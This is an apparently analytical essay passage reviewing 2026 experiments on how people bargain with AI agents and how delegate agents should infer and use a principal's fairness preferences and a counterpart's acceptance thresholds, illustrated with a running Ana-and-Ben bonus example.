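Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, observed 78 students at the University of Osaka dividing 100 points over up to three stages. The first player makes an offer. If the second player refuses it, they make a counteroffer, and if the first player refuses that, they make a final offer. With each new stage, a point loses 40 per cent of its value to the first player and 60 per cent to the second.

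If both players are selfish, the first one can offer very little. She could claim all 100 points in the last stage, which are worth 60 to her in the second stage, so the other player would have to leave her 60 in the second stage and keep 40. Those 40 are worth only 16 to the other player in the first stage, so she needs to offer only 16, but almost no student offered so little.

A third of the students bargained with each other and the rest bargained with GPT-5.4. For half of those who faced the AI, its points went to nobody. In the other half, each student had a 50 per cent chance of being paid based on what an AI had earned against somebody else, so points given to the AI could become a real person's money.

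| Students' behaviour | Human opponent | AI, points go to nobody | AI, points may reach a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average opening offer | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Even splits among 130 offers | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| Accepted opening offers below half | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |

Students offered the AI less than they offered a person, and the chance that a person would benefit did not raise the average offer. That chance did affect whether they accepted low offers from the AI. They accepted these about as often as low offers from people when the AI's points were worthless, and more often when refusing might cost somebody money.

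The AI offered exactly 40 points in 253 of its 260 opening offers. A responder can never gain by refusing 40, because they would need all 100 points in the next stage to get the same value. Yet students refused 18 of 130 offers from the AI whose points went to nobody. Some may have disliked getting less than even a machine. Others may not have understood the game yet, since students accepted nearly every low offer from the AI in later rounds. In the last five rounds, students refused low offers from people significantly more often than low offers from this AI. If Ben has never bargained with an AI, his first refusal may therefore be weak evidence of how he will respond to later offers.

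Each condition had only 26 students, and each student made several decisions, so a few stubborn people could account for many of the refusals. The results tentatively suggest that Ana's agent should make clear that its share of the bonus goes to her.

### The cost of an AI label

Ana's agent may also receive offers, and she could lose money because it is an AI. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had 2,234 people in the United States bargain in groups of three over 12 points. Any two players could agree on a division and leave the third with nothing. Every player was human, but each saw the others labelled as human or AI and did not know their own label.

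In groups with both labels, players labelled as AI earned about 18 per cent less than those labelled as human. Their behaviour is very unlikely to explain the gap, because they were people following the same rules and didn't know how they had been labelled. In their first offers, players labelled as human who faced one opponent of each kind proposed an average of 3.3 points for the "human" and 2.4 for the "AI". The AI label also made players slightly less likely to be part of the final agreement, but about 70 per cent of the earnings gap came from the smaller shares they got when included.

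Half the groups read that the AI acted independently, and half read that it acted for a person. Godazgar and colleagues expected the second description to reduce the gap, but the gap was £0.15 per round, compared with £0.16 under the first. They could not quite rule out a modest effect. This fits the results in Osaka, where people also made lower opening offers to an AI whether or not a person might gain from it. So telling Ben whom the agent represents may help when he is deciding whether to accept its offer. But Ana can't count on it to make him more generous when he makes the offer himself, which is a reason for her agent to propose first.

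These adjustments may not carry over from one country to another. Godazgar and colleagues cite evidence that responses to artificial counterparts vary across countries. To measure such differences, researchers have to observe people in each country with both human and artificial partners. The earlier finding that Indians accepted an agent's offers more often than Americans did doesn't establish such a difference, because Indian participants might accept more offers from anyone. The results for PAL, the Colored Trails agent that used data from each country, are better evidence, because only the American students were much more reliable with PAL than in earlier games. But PAL behaved differently in the three countries, and the students may have been responding to that.

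### Delegates that bargain differently from their principals

A delegate can also change the outcome by bargaining in a way its principal wouldn't. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 people, two language models from 2024 and a Bayesian agent in the same trading game. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everybody, and each player has private values for the other colours. On each turn, one player offers chips of one colour for chips of another, and the other two decide whether to accept.

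In the version with three colours, people achieved 59 per cent of the greatest possible total gain, and GPT-4o achieved 62 per cent. People tended to propose swapping equal numbers of chips, while the language models often offered more chips than they asked for. The Bayesian agents did best, achieving 74 to 80 per cent across versions of the game. They asked for more chips than they offered, and the other players often refused.

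The Bayesian agent estimates the other players' values from their responses, but it assumes they accept any trade that profits them. That assumption was correct in this experiment because each kind of player bargained only with its own kind. But Ben might refuse a profitable trade that he considers unfair, as responders did when the two Nash programs made offers in Colored Trails.

People who prefer to trade equal numbers of chips can also miss trades that divide the gain equally. Suppose a green chip is worth 50 cents to both Ana and Ben, while a blue chip is worth 60 cents to Ana and 90 cents to Ben. If Ana gives Ben one blue chip for one green chip, she loses 10 cents. If she gives him two blue chips for three green ones, they each gain 30 cents.

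*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of AI help in this game. An advisor suggested a move that the player could change, a coach commented on the player's own plan, and a delegate moved for the player without asking. Gemini 2.5 Flash filled all three roles. Each of the 243 participants played one game with each kind of help and could ignore it on any turn.

Afterwards, 44 per cent preferred the advisor and only 19 per cent the delegate. But access to the delegate was the only help that seemed to raise a group's total gain, by about 8 percentage points over the 54 per cent that groups without AI had achieved in an earlier experiment. This evidence is weak, because the improvement was not significant after a correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.10). Players also had only 60 seconds per turn, and the model took about ten of those, which left less time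 to consider its advice.

Zhu and colleagues think the advisor helped less because people changed or ignored its suggestions and went back to cautious, even-looking trades. They treat this as a loss, which makes sense in a game where the experimenters decide what each chip is worth and pay people for their gains. In a real negotiation, Ana might change a proposal because she has misjudged its value, or because she thinks it treats Ben badly. If the agent acts alone, it avoids her mistakes, but she can't object to proposals she thinks are unfair. The agent could start as an advisor, ask why she changes proposals, and act alone once she rarely changes them.

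### What an instruction leaves unsaid

Most principals will probably give their delegate a sentence or two of instructions. Suppose Ana writes, "Get me a good deal, but be fair to Ben." In the example with the ten web pages, her fair share could be $500, $600 or $720, depending on her fairness view. The instruction doesn't specify which of these she means, how far above her fair share "a good deal" may go, whether the agent may bluff, or whether she would still want to be generous if Ben tried to cheat her. The agent has to fill these gaps, and if it relies on its language model's leanings, Ben's share may depend on which model Ana chose.

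An instruction that isn't about fairness can change the division too. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between language models, in which a buyer who knew the demand for a product agreed a quantity and a payment with a seller who didn't. They varied how patient each model was told to be, separately from what delay cost its principal. This prompted patience accounted for 90 per cent of the variation their analysis could explain in how the gains were divided. The division also depended on the choice of model. When both models came from the same provider, the buyer's average share was 40 per cent for OpenAI, 50 per cent for Google and 70 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen.

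If Ana tells her agent to take its time, she may only mean that she isn't in a hurry, but the agent could treat this as an instruction to hold out for more of the bonus. The most patient setting won't necessarily earn her more, because Liang and Xu found that the best setting depends on the model and on whether it is buying or selling. No people took part in their study, so we don't know how large the effect would be in a negotiation with Ben.

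An agent's instructions reflect some of the character of the person who wrote them. Qian and colleagues describe an experiment by Imas and colleagues in which people wrote prompts for agents that then negotiated for them. The results varied more than when people negotiated directly. So using agents doesn't make everyone bargain alike, but the extra variation could come from how people write prompts as well as from what they want.

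### Asking, looking at past choices and showing sample deals

The obvious ways for Ana's agent to learn what she left out are to ask her, study her past choices, or show her sample deals and let her choose. Researchers don't yet seem to have tested these methods against each other for delegates, but the experiments described earlier show weaknesses in each.

Asking Ana is quick, and it is the only simple way to learn about conduct, such as whether she would let the agent bluff. Asking her how to divide money between two strangers also separates her view of what is fair from her own interest. However, her answer may depend on the wording, as it did with Telle and Tjøtta's spectators. If the agent simply asks whether she cares about fairness, she will probably say yes, and the agent won't learn how much she would pay for it.

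A user's past choices show what she did when she had something to lose, but not always why. If she was generous, she may have feared a refusal or been dealing with a friend. Records of similar jobs are the most useful, since people's choices in one setting often predict little about their choices in another. If her records conflict with her answers to the agent's questions, the agent should ask her about the difference instead of averaging the two.

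The agent can use sample deals to measure how much fairness is worth to Ana. It should present them as deals that Ben has already accepted, so that fear of a refusal doesn't affect her choice. Suppose the agent has already learned that Ana is an egalitarian, so she considers $500 her fair share of the $1,000. It then shows her three deals, in which she keeps $600, $700 or $800, and she chooses $700.

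In Almås and colleagues' model, keeping $800 is worth 800 − 45f to Ana, keeping $700 is worth 700 − 20f and keeping $600 is worth 600 − 5f, where f is the weight she puts on fairness. She prefers $700 to $800 only if f is above 4, and prefers $700 to $600 only if f is below about 6.7. The amount she would most like to keep is 500 + 1,000/f, so the agent can infer from her choice of $700 among the three deals that this amount is between $650 and $750.

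The sample deals have to resemble the real negotiation, and the agent's selection can influence Ana's answer. If every sample gives her at least $700, she can't show that she would be happier with $550. She also chooses on the assumption that Ben behaves decently. If he lies about how many pages he designed, the agent should show her new deals before assuming she still wants to be generous.

### An agent that offers exactly what someone will accept

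An agent that has learned Ben's acceptance threshold can use it against him. In *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents*, Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues (2026) built a mathematical model of what might happen if many agents did this. In the model, 100 human proposers and 100 human responders play ultimatum games. Each proposer offers either half or a tenth of the sum, and each responder either accepts both offers or rejects the tenth. From time to time, a person compares earnings with someone in the same role and tends to copy that person if they earn more.

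The researchers then add AI agents that never change their behaviour. A "discriminatory" AI proposer knows the minimum each responder will accept and offers exactly that, half to people who insist on half and a tenth to everyone else. People who accept a tenth earn less from it, so they have a reason to demand more. Once enough responders insist on half, human proposers who offer a tenth earn almost nothing and start offering half as well.

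An AI that always offers half gives people no reason to be strict, because lenient responders get half too. Song and colleagues report that when people nearly always copy those who earn more, generous AI proposers have no effect, but about eight discriminatory ones are enough to make fair offers and strict thresholds dominate in the long run. AI responders that always refuse offers of a tenth also work, but it takes at least 58 of them.

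The figure of eight agents is hard to reconcile with the model's own payoffs. If every person offers a tenth and eight of the 108 proposers are discriminatory agents, a strict responder earns an average of 0.5 · 8/108, or 0.037 per game, while a lenient one earns 0.1. People would almost never copy the strict responder. A strict responder earns more only when there are more than 25 such agents, so eight seem unlikely to turn a stingy population into a fair one.

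The result also depends on the settings. Full fairness was the long-run outcome in only about half of the cases the researchers tried with discriminatory agents. They report 88 per cent for agents with fixed strategies, but those cases combined generous proposers with strict responders, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. The model assumes that the AI knows every threshold perfectly, and it uses no data from people.

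Even where the model predicts fairness, people reach it because the AI gives only a tenth to anyone who would accept that little. Ben would get only a tenth until he learned to refuse it.

The table shows who gains and who loses in the bonus example, assuming people fall into Fehr and Schmidt's four types. It compares an agent that offers everyone $333 with one that knows each person's threshold and offers exactly that amount. In the last column, the agent also knows the threshold but may use it only to raise its usual offer.

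| Ben's alpha | Share of people | Same offer to everyone | Offer at his threshold | Threshold only raises offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | $333 | $0 | $333 |
| 0.5 | 30% | $333 | $250 | $333 |
| 1 | 30% | $333 | $333 | $333 |
| 4 | 10% | refuses $333 | $444 | $444 |
| Ben's average income | | $300 | $219 | $344 |
| Ana's average income | | $600 | $781 | $656 |

When the agent offers people exactly their thresholds, nobody refuses, which saves an average of $100 per bonus. But Ana gains $181, so the other $81 comes from the people in Ben's position, and the most lenient of them lose the most. The agent doesn't have to intend this. It only has to choose the offer with the highest expected score, as the Colored Trails agent did when it asked richer players for favours.

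### Why people would hide or exaggerate what they want

By definition, an offer at Ben's threshold makes him no better off than no deal. If his alpha is 0.5 and he accepts $250, he ends up $500 behind Ana, and the $250 penalty for being behind cancels his gain. He therefore loses nothing, by his own valuation, if he refuses. If the agent infers from his refusal that his alpha is 4, it will offer him $444 next time, which is worth about $389 to him after the penalty.

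The closer an agent's offers are to the least people will accept, the less they lose by bluffing. If the agent had offered him $333 instead, he would have had to give up a gain of $167 to look stricter. People therefore have less reason to deceive an agent that leaves them some of the gain.

Ben could also try to stay unknown, for example by refusing to answer questions or share his records. An agent with no information about him offers $333, more than the $250 it would offer if it had his threshold. But this protects him only as long as stricter people stay unknown too. If everyone with an alpha of 1 or 4 can prove how strict they are and does so, the agent can infer that anyone who stays silent has an alpha of 0 or 0.5, and its best offer to them falls to $250.

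If Ben also has an agent, he can exaggerate without having to refuse anything himself. He could tell it to reject anything below $450, although he would accept $250. Ana's agent would then learn his instructions rather than his preferences. Niszczota and Antoniou's results suggest that other people wouldn't think worse of a refusal because an AI made it. But if Ana also exaggerates and tells her agent to keep at least $600, the two agents will demand $1,050 between them and lose the whole bonus, even if she and Ben would both have been content with half.

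People who expect an agent to use what it learns against them have an incentive to misrepresent their preferences, and better inference won't remove it. Qian and colleagues note that no decentralised form of bargaining with private information can guarantee both that the parties make every worthwhile trade and that honesty is always in their interest.

### Should agents infer thresholds at all?

The best argument for letting agents infer people's thresholds is that refusals waste money. In the table, the strictest tenth of people get nothing when the agent offers everyone the same amount, and $444 when it knows their thresholds. An agent that cannot learn about Ben as an individual may also fall back on averages for his profession or country, which are less accurate and treat people differently because of the groups they belong to. A ban would also be hard to define, because any negotiator,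 human or AI, who considers whether the other side will accept an offer is estimating a threshold. The Osaka students who faced an AI were somewhat more likely than the others to report testing how little their counterpart would accept.

The case against is that a skilled agent could do this to thousands of people at once, using records they never expected anyone to use in a negotiation. It would offer the least to those who ask for the least. Qian and colleagues also warn that repeated dealings with agents that extract as much as they can may weaken people's fairness norms. If people learn to refuse reasonable offers from agents, they may start refusing them from each other. Agents would also have worse data to learn from, since they could no longer treat a refusal as a sign of what someone considers fair.

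These objections are mostly about using a threshold to lower an offer, which the rule in the last column of the table forbids. Under that rule, both Ana and the people in Ben's position earn more on average than when the agent offers everyone $333, and no type is worse off. People would still have a reason to exaggerate, but a weaker one. A selfish Ben would have to refuse $333 to raise his next offer by $111, so he would need more than three further bonuses to come out ahead. If the agent instead offered exactly what he would accept, it would offer him nothing, and he could refuse without losing any money.

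The rule would cost Ana $125 more per bonus than offers at the threshold, so some principals would ignore it. Ben couldn't easily catch them, because he sees only his own offer, not what the agent would have offered someone harder to please. A platform that handles many such negotiations could check by comparing the offers an agent makes to people who did similar work.
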